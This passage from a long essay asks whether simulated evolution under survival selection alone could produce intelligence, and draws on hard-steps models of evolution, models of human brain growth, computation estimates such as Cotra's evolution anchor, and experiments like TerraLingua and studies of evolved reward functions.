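Shulman and Bostrom add their own doubts. All these animals inherited nerve cells from the same ancestor, and the evolution of nerve cells might have taken extraordinary luck. The ancestor might also have had some obscure feature that made clever descendants possible later. Eyes, for instance, evolved separately many times, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. And an octopus brain might be a dead end, just as a chess program can beat any human at chess without being a step towards doing anything else.

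The animals also shared a planet, so a single event could have affected the evolution of intelligence in several of them. The asteroid impact that ended the age of dinosaurs could have made room for both clever birds and clever mammals, though it is harder to see how it would have helped octopuses.

Even with these discounts, the evidence counts against artificial life becoming only good at surviving, at least in a world that starts with something like an early nervous system. On Earth, flexible, problem-solving animals evolved several times from such a start. Human-level intelligence evolved once, which is weaker evidence than it seems, either for or against such intelligence evolving easily. Humans took over the niche for intelligent tool-users and may have driven the other human species to extinction. If the first such species usually does this, most civilisations will find no other species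 as intelligent on their planet, even where intelligence evolves easily.

### Counting the hard steps

The timing of our evolution is also evidence. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that it points to a series of very unlikely events, and he updated the argument in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

A "hard" step is one that would usually take much longer than the time available. In Carter's example, throwing two sixes in a row is easy with hundreds of throws but hard with a dozen. Suppose a planet stays habitable for a time *T*, and intelligence requires one hard step. On most such planets the step never happens, but where it does, it is about equally likely to happen at any moment during *T*, so on average it happens halfway through.

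Now suppose there are *n* hard steps that have to happen in order. On the lucky planets, their dates are scattered like *n* points dropped at random on a line of length *T*. The points cut the line into *n* + 1 pieces, all with the same average length, and the last piece is the time that remains after intelligence appears. Its expected length is

*T* / (*n* + 1).

Carter takes the Earth's habitable period to be about 6 billion years, of which we have used about five sixths. With five hard steps, the formula gives an expected remainder of 6/6, or 1 billion years, which fits. (In 1983 Carter had assumed a window of 10 billion years, about half of it gone, which fits a single step. Later climate research shortened the Earth's future.)

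But the scatter is large. The chance that a lucky planet still has at least a billion of its 6 billion years left is (5/6)^*n*:

| Hard steps | Expected time left (billions of years) | Chance of at least 1 billion years left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 83% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 69% |
| 5 | 1.0 | 40% |
| 10 | 0.55 | 16% |
| 20 | 0.29 | 3% |

The time we have left therefore makes dozens of hard steps unlikely, but it does little to distinguish one step from five. Even with a single hard step, a planet would have a billion years or less left about one time in six.

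The dates also can't show how hard the steps were. Shulman and Bostrom quote an illustration by the economist Robin Hanson, in which people have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only from those who succeed. The locks normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Among the people who succeed, the three hardest locks all take about the same time, 0.2 or 0.3 hours. Those times would be about the same even if one of the three normally took a million years.

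If evolution must complete five steps, and each takes on average ten times as long as a planet stays habitable, about one planet in 13 million would complete them all. If each step takes on average a hundred times as long as the planet stays habitable, about one in 1.2 trillion would. Among the planets that complete all five, the expected date of each step is practically the same in both cases.

The model is more useful for judging which stages of evolution needed the luck. If the last of five hard steps happened just now, the other four are scattered over the previous 5 billion years, and the chance that any of them fell within the 6 million years since our split from chimpanzees is about half a percent. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one hard step happened in that time, and few since the first nervous systems. Most of the luck would then have been needed for steps like the origin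 of life and of complex cells. A programmer can supply some equivalent of those, as Ray did by writing Tierra's first self-copying program by hand. But a simulation would still have to repeat the last step on everybody's list, which is human intelligence itself.

### Were the steps hard at all?

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, doubt that there were any hard steps. (This is the geobiologist Daniel Mills, not the Mills who worked with Spiegelman.) They examine the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans. These appear to fit Carter's model rather well, since each seems to have happened once and the gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, with modest variation.

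But something that seems to have happened once may have happened more often and left no trace. Plants and algae descend from a cell that took in a photosynthesising bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long treated this as a unique event. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same with a different bacterium, only 90 to 140 million years ago. Biologists know of three such species, and if those had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that they had existed.

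An event that was not improbable may also have happened only once because the first success prevented later ones. Once cyanobacteria were producing oxygen efficiently, they could have outcompeted any newcomer that was just beginning to evolve the same chemistry. Mills and colleagues suggest that humans may have outcompeted their relatives, including the Neanderthals, in a similar way.

Mills and colleagues object mainly to a step in Carter's reasoning. Carter asked why, if intelligence evolves easily, we don't find ourselves on a much younger Earth, and could not think of a reason for the delay. They propose that the atmosphere had too little oxygen. People can't live permanently with much less than 53 to 59 percent of today's level, and the atmosphere did not reliably contain that much until about 400 million years ago. Humans therefore could not have lived permanently on Earth for the first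 91 percent of its history, however easily they might have evolved. Fire needs even more oxygen, about 88 percent of today's level, so an industrial civilisation based on burning fuel could not have come earlier either.

Carter had an answer to this in 2007. Living things produced the oxygen, so its rise may itself be one of the hard steps, or a consequence of one. His answer therefore depends largely on whether oxygen would eventually build up on any planet with photosynthesis. Mills and colleagues cite models in which it would, but they accept that if the rise was unlikely, a version of the hard-steps model survives with geological steps in place of biological ones. They show that the dates fit a history of easy steps about as well as one of lucky steps, so premise 5 can't rest on the dates, but they don't claim to have refuted Carter. Future telescopes may help, since oxygen-rich atmospheres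 should be common on older Earth-like planets if the steps were easy, and rare if they were hard.

Simulations let experimenters investigate why an ability evolved only once without waiting for telescopes to find life elsewhere. If an ability evolves only once in a run, it might be improbable, or the first organisms to have it might have kept others from evolving it. Experimenters can distinguish these explanations by starting many separate runs and counting how many produce the ability. They can also remove the organisms that first evolved it and see whether it evolves again.

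### Why human brains grew

All of this treats human intelligence as an event with some probability, so it would help to know what caused it. The brain tripled in size in our lineage over the past four million years. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) explains that the cause is hard to find because this happened in only one lineage and nobody can repeat it.

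Most researchers have compared living species instead. Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021), in *Why big brains?*, found that brain size is consistently associated with diet in primates and with home range size in carnivores, with some support for social life as a factor in primates. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* reports that the distance primates travel each day is related to the size of the whole brain and of both regions studied, while population density has a similarly strong relationship with only one of the regions. Across 1,886 bird species, Hardie and Cooney (2022), in *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds*, found effects of foraging and of how chicks develop, but the social effects were the opposite of what the theory that social life drives brain size predicts. As González-Forero and Gómez-Robles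 point out, none of these correlations shows what caused what. Large groups might favour large brains, or animals with large brains might be better at living in large groups.

In 2018, González-Forero and Andy Gardner built a mathematical model of how a female divides her energy between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body as she grows. A kilogram of brain takes about ten times as much energy to maintain as a kilogram of ordinary body tissue, a figure based on measurements. The brain lets her learn skills that bring in more energy. She uses them in four kinds of challenge: finding food alone, finding it with a partner, outwitting another individual, and competing as a pair against another pair.

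Finding food alone favoured larger brains. Cooperation favoured smaller ones, because an individual could rely on her partner's brain and save energy on her own. Competition between individuals started arms races, but these didn't lead to stable brains of human size, because such brains used too much energy. These results are a reason for caution about McNally and colleagues' evolved game-players, whose networks grew as cooperation spread, because those players had no food to find and gave up very little for each extra node.

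Hard foraging wasn't enough either. Brains reached human size in the model only if already skilled individuals still gained a good deal from learning more. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture could have this effect, since people can keep learning from what others know. But their model doesn't include culture, only benefits from learning that diminish slowly. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) put learning and culture at the centre of their model of brain expansion.

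### Brains as a by-product

The 2018 model could calculate only where evolution would end up. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) modelled the path it would take. When the conditions changed to those that produce modern humans, the adult brain grew from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms. Yet selection acted directly only on the number of mature egg follicles, which determines fertility in the model, and not on brain size or skill.

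The brain grew because its size was linked through development to fertility later in life. Without that link, the brain doesn't evolve. A female who puts energy into her brain when she is young has less for reproduction at first, but her skills later bring in more energy, and she can support more follicles. Mutations that enlarge the brain therefore tend to increase later fertility, so selection for that fertility also enlarges the brain.

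González-Forero and Gómez-Robles accurately call the large brain a by-product, but a by-product can still be useful. A farmer who breeds cows only for milk will also get bigger udders, because udders produce the milk. Brains in the model similarly grow because they help to get food. They are not under direct selection because González-Forero's model keeps survival constant and makes fertility depend only on follicles. The result therefore shows that selection for reproduction alone can be enough to enlarge the brain, if growth and food-gathering link brain size to reproduction, not that intelligence was useless to our ancestors.

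The outcome also depended on the ancestors' body size. Under the same human conditions, a population with large-bodied ancestors evolved human-sized brains, while one with small-bodied ancestors could lose its brain altogether. The brain expanded from both starting points only when all the challenges were ecological.

These results come from one model, and it has faults. Its females grow more slowly than real ones and become fertile before their last growth spurt instead of after it. González-Forero accepts that the model shows how brains of human size could have evolved, but not why they did. The model also treats skill as a single number, so it cannot distinguish planning from a very good memory.

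### What a designer could take from this

If large brains did evolve this way, rewarding intelligence may be unnecessary, and adding rivals for the agents to outwit may not be enough. The designer would need agents that grow up. In Bejjani and colleagues' world, agents are born with a complete network of fixed size, so they can't put energy into brain growth early in life and benefit from it later. Polyworld comes closer because every neuron uses energy, but its agents are also born with all their neurons. A better test would let agents grow their brains using the same energy they need to reproduce, in a world where getting food takes skill and practice keeps improving that skill.

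It would also need several different ancestors. A designer who started with only the small-bodied one might see its descendants' brains shrink away and conclude that selection for survival never favours brains.

Brain size is not a reliable measure of success in such a simulation, because a trait that grows through its link with another trait can grow for many reasons. Yaeger and colleagues bred agents that had highly complex brains but mostly spun around. One way to test whether brains grow because they help agents find food is to run the simulation twice, once as designed and once with food that reaches every agent regardless of skill. If brains grow just as large in the second run, helping agents find food was not the reason.

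## How much computation it would take, and what learned models change

Running a world twice, once with food that depends on skill and once with food that doesn't, doubles the computation needed. The doubling matters little for a small world but a great deal for one the size of the Earth, and nobody knows how large a world would have to be for minds to evolve in it.

Estimates usually multiply the number of nervous systems alive at once by the operations per second needed to simulate each one and by the length of time evolution runs. An operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication. Simulating a million worms at 10,000 operations per second each for a million seconds of simulated time would take 10^6 × 10^4 × 10^6 = 10^16 operations.

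### Two counts of what evolution used

Shulman and Bostrom count neurons instead of animals. They assume about 10^19 insects, each with the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, for a total of 10^24 neurons. They then multiply by ten to cover all other animals, which gives 10^25. This estimate is deliberately high, since most small insects probably have only a few thousand neurons. Before farming there were fewer than 10 million people, with fewer than 10^11 neurons each, so humans had less than a ten-millionth of the estimated total.

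Shulman and Bostrom then imagine running a billion years of evolution in a single year. The computer has to work a billion times as fast as it would in real time, and the speed it needs depends mostly on how much detail each neuron gets:

| Model of the neuron | Operations per neuron per simulated second | Operations per second for a one-year run |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract, with groups of neurons lumped together | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 |
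| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 |
| Electrically realistic | 1.2 million | 10^40 |
| Divided into many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 |

They give the range as 10^31 to 10^44 operations a second. The top matches their inputs, but the bottom looks a thousand times too low, since it would allow each neuron only one operation every 1,000 seconds. Even the bottom figure was far beyond the fastest supercomputer when they wrote, which performed 10^16 operations a second. Computers were then getting ten times faster about every 6.7 years, and at that rate they would have taken about a century to reach 10^31.

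Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate in 2020, in a long report that tried to forecast when AI would transform the world. One of Cotra's yardsticks, the "evolution anchor", is the computation performed by all animal brains since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 creatures were alive at any time and that the average one did about as much computing as a nematode worm, which Cotra put at 10,000 operations a second. Together they perform 10^25 operations a second. The first neurons appeared roughly 600 million years ago, or about 10^16 seconds, so the total is

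10^21 × 10^4 × 10^16 = 10^41 operations.

(*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a look back at the forecast from 2026, gives the anchor as 10^45, but Cotra's own text has 10^41.)

Multiplying Shulman and Bostrom's speeds by the 3 × 10^7 seconds in a year makes their estimate comparable with Cotra's. With their very simple neurons, the total is about 3 × 10^44 operations, 3,000 times Cotra's figure. A nematode has 302 neurons, so Cotra's world contains about a thirtieth as many neurons as theirs, and each neuron gets about a thirtieth as many operations. A shorter duration accounts for the remaining factor of three. None of these differences reflects a disagreement about how evolution works.

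### What the counts leave out

Natural evolution was a wasteful way to make minds. It keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Much of its selection goes into contests between parasites and immune systems, and where most animals die young, they have little time to benefit from learning. Shulman and Bostrom expect that a designer could avoid much of this waste, but they don't know whether that would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Cotra also assumed that methods would improve, and expected the evolution anchor to fall to about 10^36 by 2100.

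Some of these savings would change the question, though. Shulman and Bostrom's suggestions include a smooth series of increasingly difficult intelligence tests and an artificial environment that favours abstract reasoning over fast reflexes. A designer who selects for test scores is rewarding a task, and no longer learns what survival selection would produce. To learn that, a designer can still start with working neurons, leave out most of the insects and filter out hopeless mutations, but can't reward intelligence directly. So the savings are smaller, perhaps much smaller, for testing whether survival selection produces intelligence than for building a mind.

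Both counts also err in the other direction, because they cover only brains. Neurons respond to an animal's surroundings, so a simulation also has to compute what each animal sees, touches and eats. Critics of Cotra's estimate have made this point in online debate, and they suspect that the omission could make the estimate too low by many orders of magnitude. Cotra's report assumes that running the agents takes far more computation than running their world. That is plainly true of a model that only reads text. Cotra was less sure about rich simulated worlds, but noted that agents that play video games use roughly as much computation as the games themselves.

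How much this matters depends on whether the computation for simulating the world is allotted by area or by animal. Suppose the world gets 10^25 operations a second, as much as all the brains in Cotra's estimate, which would only double the total. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10^14 square metres, so each plot of ten metres by ten would get 2 × 10^12 operations a second, about four times what the computer recommended for the game *Minecraft* can do. If the same computation is instead divided among 10^21 worms, each worm gets 10,000 operations a second to simulate everything it touches and smells. Giving each worm as much computation as the recommended *Minecraft* computer provides would raise the total to about 5 × 10^48 operations.

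Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the simulation needs accurate physics down to the smallest scale, a requirement sceptics could insist on and one that would make the project permanently infeasible. The evidence so far supports them, since foraging by sight evolved on Polyworld's flat plane. Putting the agents into robots would let the real world supply the physics, but robots operate in real time, so important stretches of evolution might take millions of years to repeat.

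Both counts also describe a single Earth, so they are too low if most planets like ours never produce intelligence.

### The energy bill

The roboticist Winfield, in *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, asks how much energy an evolved mind would take. The formula is

*E* = *g* × *p* × *e*,

where *g* is the number of generations, *p* is the size of the population and *e* is the energy needed to simulate and test one creature.

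Winfield starts with a simulated robot whose network is about the size of a nematode's. Simulating it takes about 9 joules an hour, some 2,000 times what a real one-milligram animal uses. Based on the number of connections, a creature with a human-sized brain would need 10^10 to 10^12 times as much energy. Testing it would also take longer, since it has more to do. Winfield settles on 0.1 exajoules per creature (an exajoule is 10^18 joules), enough for about 15 months of simulation at the top of that range. Winfield then multiplies by only a million, a figure "very optimistically" chosen, to cover the generations, the population, the other species evolving alongside and the failed runs. The total is 100,000 exajoules, or about 200 years of humanity's energy use at the 2010 rate.

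A million simulated lives is indeed very few. An H100, a common AI chip, performs at best about 10^12 operations per joule. At that efficiency, Winfield's energy estimate for a million lives would allow 10^35 operations, a millionth of Cotra's total of 10^41. Cotra's total would take nearly 200 million years of human energy use. For a single creature, however, Winfield's estimate is higher than Cotra's. His 0.1 exajoules would allow 10^29 operations, about 100,000 times the 10^24 that a human brain would perform in thirty years at Cotra's estimate of 10^15 operations a second.

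For comparison, Winfield estimates lower and upper bounds for the energy that natural evolution used to produce humans. The lower bound, 8,000 exajoules, adds up the food energy of seven ancestral species over about 3.5 billion years. The upper bound, 5.7 × 10^12 exajoules, is all the sunlight available to living things over the same period. The bounds are nearly nine orders of magnitude apart, so they do little to narrow the estimate, but they make it hard to believe that anyone will repeat evolution by brute force without much greater efficiency.

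### How small the existing runs are

The following is a rough estimate of how the largest survival-only simulation compares. In the biggest worlds where Bejjani and colleagues gave agents sight, about 63,000 agents were alive on average. Each had a network of 22,529 parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, and the runs lasted 1.7 million steps. A network like this needs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each decision. The networks therefore performed about

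63,000 × 22,529 × 2 × 1.7 million ≈ 5 × 10^15 operations.

Cotra's figure is about 25 orders of magnitude larger. The animals in that estimate together perform 5 × 10^15 operations in half a billionth of a second.

Counting the computation used to simulate the environment narrows the gap only a little. At the speed the team reports, such a run takes about 12 hours on one H100, which could perform at most about 4 × 10^19 operations in that time. The agents' networks account for only a ten-thousandth of that. Much of the rest probably went unused, because chips seldom run near their peak, and the remainder went to simulating the movement of water, food and bodies and to keeping records. Even if all 4 × 10^19 operations counted, the run would still be 21 orders of magnitude short.

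So the failure of such runs to produce minds is only weak evidence about larger ones. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that survival selection never produces a mind, however large the simulation. If it can, they think the computation required is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude from 10^11 to 10^41 operations. A failed run of about 10^16 operations rules out 5 of those 30 orders, which should raise their confidence that minds never evolve from 50 percent to about 55 percent. For most people the rise should be even smaller, because hardly anybody expected a mind to evolve in as few as 10^11 operations.

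Cotra's estimate doesn't explain every disappointing result. Many simulated worlds levelled off with computing time to spare. A vastly bigger computer wouldn't help much in Geb, where complexity grew only logarithmically, and it wouldn't give Bejjani and colleagues' agents a memory. Extra computation lets evolution try more variants and larger worlds, but this helps only if the rules allow something better to be found. Premise 4, that nothing in a simulated world keeps raising the demand on its agents, is a claim about those rules, so the estimate is not a reason to dismiss the evidence for it.

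### General ability from human-made data

The AI systems that can now handle a wide range of problems are language models, which are large neural networks trained on text rather than evolved in a simulation. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes how Anthropic trains its Claude models in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns the patterns in a huge body of text, and its developers measure how well it can compress that text. They then use reinforcement learning to train it on tasks such as solving science problems and writing code.

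According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, and many used considerably fewer. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) adds that this figure includes reinforcement learning, and a reply there points out that the very largest models may have used more. But even 10^27 operations would be 14 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor of 10^41. So at least one route to a general problem-solver takes far fewer operations than the anchor.

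Blank agents could still need that much computation, because language models don't start from nothing. They learn from text written by people, whose brains had already done much of the computation. By Cotra's figure for the brain, 10^26 operations is about what a hundred human brains perform in thirty years. The training text draws on the work of far more people than that, who learned from earlier generations, and their brains took the whole of evolution to produce. A fair account of the computation behind a language model should include some share of this, but nobody knows how large a share.

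Training also gives a network far more guidance than survival gives a lineage. When a language model predicts the wrong word, the training procedure calculates which way to adjust each parameter to make the right word more likely. In a survival world, selection depends only on how many offspring an agent leaves over its whole life. If it leaves three instead of two, nothing indicates which of its 22,529 parameters made the difference.

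Developers also choose what the models get better at. They reward a Claude model for solving a science problem, whether or not the solution would help anything to reproduce. Language models show that complex abilities are easier to find than the second of the five premises suggests, provided that the search has human examples and detailed corrections. But these models have no bearing on whether a lineage of replicators would ever have a use for those abilities.

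The success of language models gives one reason to distrust the evolutionary estimates, including the pessimistic ones. Cotra's forecast centred on the 2050s, which now looks too late, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes the error mainly to one parameter. Cotra had assumed that training methods would become about 30 percent more efficient each year, but they became about three times as efficient each year. Over six years, that is a factor of roughly 730 instead of 5. Cotra had said this was the least researched part of the model. Efficiency is even less well understood for simulated evolution, where the estimated savings range from 5 to 25 orders of magnitude. If the savings came to 25, 10^16 operations would be enough, and a run like Bejjani and colleagues' would already be about half the required size. That seems very unlikely, but the estimates alone can't rule it out.

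### Letting a language model write the mutations

Evolution can also start from a learned model instead of blank agents. One way is to keep variation and selection but have a language model propose changes in place of random copying errors.

The best-known example is AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system in which language models rewrite programs, and the versions that score best on an automatic test are selected to be rewritten again. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) describes how AlphaEvolve has found new methods for multiplying matrices, scheduling work and designing computer chips. The models could not have produced these results from recall alone, so the evolutionary loop contributed something. But programs were selected only for how well they did a set task, and the models could already program when the first round began.

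A change proposed by a language model takes far more computation than a random one, so whether to use the model depends on how often random changes work. Suppose that testing a program takes 10^9 operations, that a language model uses 10^13 to write a new version, and that one version in a hundred is an improvement. Each improvement then takes about 10^15 operations. If one random change in 100 million is an improvement, blind mutation needs 10^17 operations per improvement, a hundred times as many as the language model. If one random change in 10,000 is an improvement, blind mutation needs only 10^13, a hundredth as many as the language model. Kumar and colleagues note that in search spaces where most changes break the program, a language model can speed up the search by orders of magnitude.

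Their own system, Digital Red Queen, applies the idea to an arms race. It evolves programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which programs called warriors fight in a circular memory, typically of 8,000 cells. The simulator runs one instruction of each warrior in turn, and the last warrior running wins. Any warrior can overwrite any cell, and a warrior crashes if it executes a certain illegal instruction, so a common strategy is to scatter that instruction across the memory. Other warriors copy themselves to many places, or scan for the enemy before attacking.

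Digital Red Queen starts with one warrior and evolves a second that beats it, then a third that does well against both. Each later warrior is likewise evolved against all the earlier champions. The language model receives a short manual of the programming language and an existing warrior, and is told to modify the warrior in ways that might improve it. It doesn't see the results of the battles. Within each round, the system groups the variants by how many processes they start and how much of the memory they cover, and it keeps the best in each group. A mediocre warrior with an unusual style can therefore survive and be modified into a better one.

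When Kumar and colleagues evolved warriors for one round, each against a single opponent, they got specialists. Together these could beat or draw with 283 of 294 warriors written by people, but any one of them beat only about 28 percent. Over many rounds, the champions became more general and did better against human-written warriors they had not faced before. Champions from separate runs also came to behave more alike, which Kumar and colleagues compare to the separate evolution of eyes in insects and mammals.

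This is good evidence that rivalry can produce general skill where a fixed target produces brittle tricks, but it doesn't show that rivalry keeps raising the skill needed to win. The old champions never change, so, as Kumar and colleagues point out, each new one changes the pressure less than the one before. The second champion makes up half of the opposition when it joins, and the twentieth only a twentieth. The convergence on one general-purpose style may be a sign that the race is settling down.

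The intelligence also did not evolve, because it was all in the language model, which did not change between rounds. The warriors that did evolve are short programs for winning one game. They also don't face survival selection in the strict sense. A warrior may copy itself throughout memory during a battle, but it reaches the next round only if the system scores it highly and keeps it.

### Agents that start out knowing about people

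*TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, puts language models inside the simulated world, whereas in *Digital Red Queen* the model edits the creatures from outside. A model such as GPT-5.1 controls each agent on *TerraLingua*'s grid. Agents need energy, which is limited, and they eventually die. They can move, trade energy, send messages and reproduce. They can also write texts, called artifacts, which remain after the writer dies and which other agents can read and revise.

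The models' parameters are frozen, so nothing an agent learns changes its network, and its children's networks are no better than its own. The variation is mainly in the artifacts, along with personality traits that the researchers use to make agents differ. Energy and lifespan determine which agents persist. Agents write artifacts without a score to guide them, and the world preserves what they write. An artifact matters to later generations if agents find it worth using.

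The agents developed cooperative norms, divided work and tried to set up forms of government. Their artifacts formed branching lineages in which later texts built on earlier ones, and the team considers this consistent with cumulative culture. Runs that began alike turned out differently, and the team traced some of the differences to particular inventions or ways of organising.

No blank agents in the earlier simulations came near cumulative culture, but *TerraLingua*'s agents started close to it. Their language models had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing about norms, jobs and constitutions. If a group of these agents drafts rules for sharing food, it may be inventing an institution or reproducing one from that writing, and the behaviour looks the same in both cases. *TerraLingua* also used another language model, the "AI Anthropologist", to interpret the records.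 It takes no part in the simulated world, so it can't influence events, but it also learned from human writing and might too readily interpret a few messages about who should be in charge as evidence of a government.

The ladder's test for cumulative culture, whether a group outperforms any lone agent, would help here. For language models, the group should be compared with a single agent that has the same model and as much computation as the whole group. If the group's artifacts contain solutions that the single agent never finds, the culture has added something to what the models started with.

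Worlds like this could also test premise 3 by starting with intelligent agents and checking whether their descendants stay intelligent, whereas most experiments start with simple responses and test whether intelligence evolves. *TerraLingua* can't test this because its parameters are frozen, so no agent can have a child with a smaller model. Suppose instead that a child could inherit either its parent's model or a smaller one, and that every operation used some of the energy an agent needs to reproduce. If a fixed response usually suffices, the large models should disappear within some number of generations, leaving foragers that use little computation. If the large models persisted, even after the old artifacts had been wiped, selection for survival would be maintaining intelligence, though the designers would still have supplied it.

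## Whether survival drives and intelligence exclude each other

A forager with a large language model and a forager with a small one would both need energy and would differ only in how well they got it. The argument that artificial life would stay simple doesn't account for this difference, because it depends on the assumption that survival drives exclude intelligence.

A drive is a built-in tendency to seek or avoid something, such as food, mates or damage. Ability is how well an agent achieves what it seeks. An agent can have few drives or many, and pursue them badly or well:

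| | Low ability | High ability |
|---|---|---|
| Few drives | Grabowski's programs that climb towards a chemical peak | A Go program that only tries to win |
| Many drives | Polyworld's cannibals, which eat, mate and fight by crude rules | Human beings |

The Go program is a weaker example than the others, since it is good at only one game. But the human example is enough to refute the assumption. People inherited hunger, fear of injury and sexual desire from ancestors who survived because of them, and people are also the most intelligent animals we know of. It is still an open question when selection adds high ability to existing drives.

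### How selection makes drives

An animal that learns has to tell good outcomes from bad ones, and it can't learn all of that from experience. As Batali and Grundy (1996) explain in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, learning which outcomes are good requires another evaluation to guide the learning. If that evaluation were also learned, it would need another, and so on without end. At least one evaluation must therefore be innate.

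Hinton and Nowlan had built this evaluation in, but in 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman let it evolve. Their agents live on a grid with food, predators and hiding places, and reproduce once they have stored enough energy, without any outside scoring. Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, explain that each agent has two neural networks. The evaluation network, which stays fixed for life, turns what the agent senses into a number for how good its situation is. The action network chooses the next move and changes with experience. At each step, the change in the evaluation since the previous step acts as a reward or punishment for the last move.

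If the evaluation rises from, say, 0.4 to 0.6 when an agent steps up to a plant, the action network changes so that the agent is more likely to repeat the move in the same situation. An agent whose evaluation network gives high values to predators would learn just as readily to approach them, and would probably die before it reproduced. Selection in this world therefore acts on goals as well as behaviour. Both come from a 336-bit genome that encodes 84 connection strengths.

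Ackley and Littman ran 100 populations with both evolution and learning, and 100 with each of four alternatives. Each run ended when every agent had died or a million steps had passed. Mitchell reports in *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms* that the populations with both lasted longest, closely followed by those that learned without evolving. Populations that evolved without learning did little better than those with fixed random networks, and both did considerably worse than agents that moved at random. Ackley and Littman suspected that a good evaluation network is easier to find than a good action network. A random genome might happen to favour being near food, and the agent could then learn how to get there.

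Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt this world in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*. The original report left out many settings, so they had to choose their own. They also tried a different controller, a list of two rules with adjustable conditions. They ran 4,000 trials with each controller, and each trial lasted up to 2,000 steps.

| What the agents could do | Average survival of the population, neural network | Average survival of the population, rule list |
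|---|---|---|
| Evolve and learn | 1,075 steps | 1,277 steps |
| Learn only | 1,015 steps | 1,149 steps |
| Evolve only | 837 steps | 1,013 steps |

Neural networks that evolved without learning again did worse than agents that moved at random, which lasted 864 steps. Even among neural populations that both evolved and learned, half had died out by step 888, which left evolution little time to improve anything. So the experiment mostly compares what random starting controllers can do with and without learning. The kind of controller also mattered more than evolution did, since rule lists that only learned outlasted neural networks that both evolved and learned.

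One of Ackley and Littman's populations survived long enough for evolution to matter. They tracked how fast different genes changed, because genes that agents depend on change slowly as selection removes harmful changes. The genes for evaluating food changed least during the first 600,000 steps, and the genes for acting towards food changed least after that. Ackley and Littman inferred that agents at first had to learn to approach food, guided by an inherited goal, and that their descendants approached it from birth. Once the response was innate, the goal mattered less. This was only one run, but it fits premise 3, that a fixed response usually suffices.

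They also found that a good inherited response protects a badly adapted learning system from selection, an effect they called shielding. An agent that walks to food by instinct can have a poor evaluation network without starving. A long-surviving lineage may therefore have goals that poorly match its behaviour.

### Goals that differ from fitness

Ackley and Littman's evaluation networks received the agent's health and energy directly as inputs, which made evaluation fairly easy. Batali and Grundy gave their agents less helpful input, in abstract worlds with sixteen states and four actions. In some of these worlds, the agents evolved evaluations accurate enough to guide learning. The evaluations also contained systematic distortions, which often led to better behaviour than undistorted evaluations would have.

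Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which goals best serve fitness. They separated the reward function, which rates each moment of a learning agent's life, from the fitness function, which scores the whole life. They then gave agents thousands of different reward functions, ran each agent in randomly arranged worlds, and looked for the reward function that led to the highest average fitness.

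In one experiment, the agent lived on a grid of 36 cells with food in one corner and water in another. Eating kept it from being hungry for one step, and each step without hunger added one point of fitness. Drinking added nothing. But a thirsty agent couldn't eat, and after each drink it had a 10 percent chance per step of becoming thirsty again. These were the rewards in the best of 3,240 reward functions:

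| State | Fitness per step | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The gap of 0.04 between the first two rows comes from a drive to drink. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone penalized thirst. The size of the penalty also mattered, because agents with too large a penalty drank enough but ate too little.

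In the other experiment, the food was in two boxes. The agent had to open a closed box and eat at once, before the food escaped. In one version the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so the agent could not add to its fitness during that time. The best reward function made hunger slightly less unpleasant while a box was half open. Agents with this reward opened empty boxes throughout the first half of their lives and were ready to eat the food when it appeared. Agents whose reward depended only on eating still had to learn how the boxes worked.

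Singh and colleagues compare the box-opening to play and curiosity. The box-opening also illustrates why evolved agents need not aim at reproduction. Over many lives, selection favours drives that lead to more offspring, but an individual agent acts on the drives it has, even when they no longer help it reproduce. People who use contraception, for example, satisfy an inherited drive while preventing the reproduction that caused selection to favour it.

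This weakens the inference from premise 1 to a world of mere copiers. Selection keeps whatever leaves the most copies, but we can infer little from that about what the agents themselves will seek, since a drive to explore can be among the things that leave more copies. However, Singh and colleagues found their reward functions by trying every candidate on a list, and they wrote the fitness function themselves. Their agents also began with the ability to learn. The experiments show which drives selection would favour in such agents, but not how easily those drives would evolve.

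### Whether a simple goal is enough

Some researchers think that even a goal as simple as avoiding hunger could produce intelligence. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and colleagues (2021) propose that all the abilities associated with intelligence can be understood as serving to maximise reward, and that agents which learn by trial and error to maximise reward could acquire most or all of these abilities. For example, they argue that a squirrel needs to recognise good nuts, plan where to store them, remember where they are and mislead other squirrels about them to keep its hunger down.

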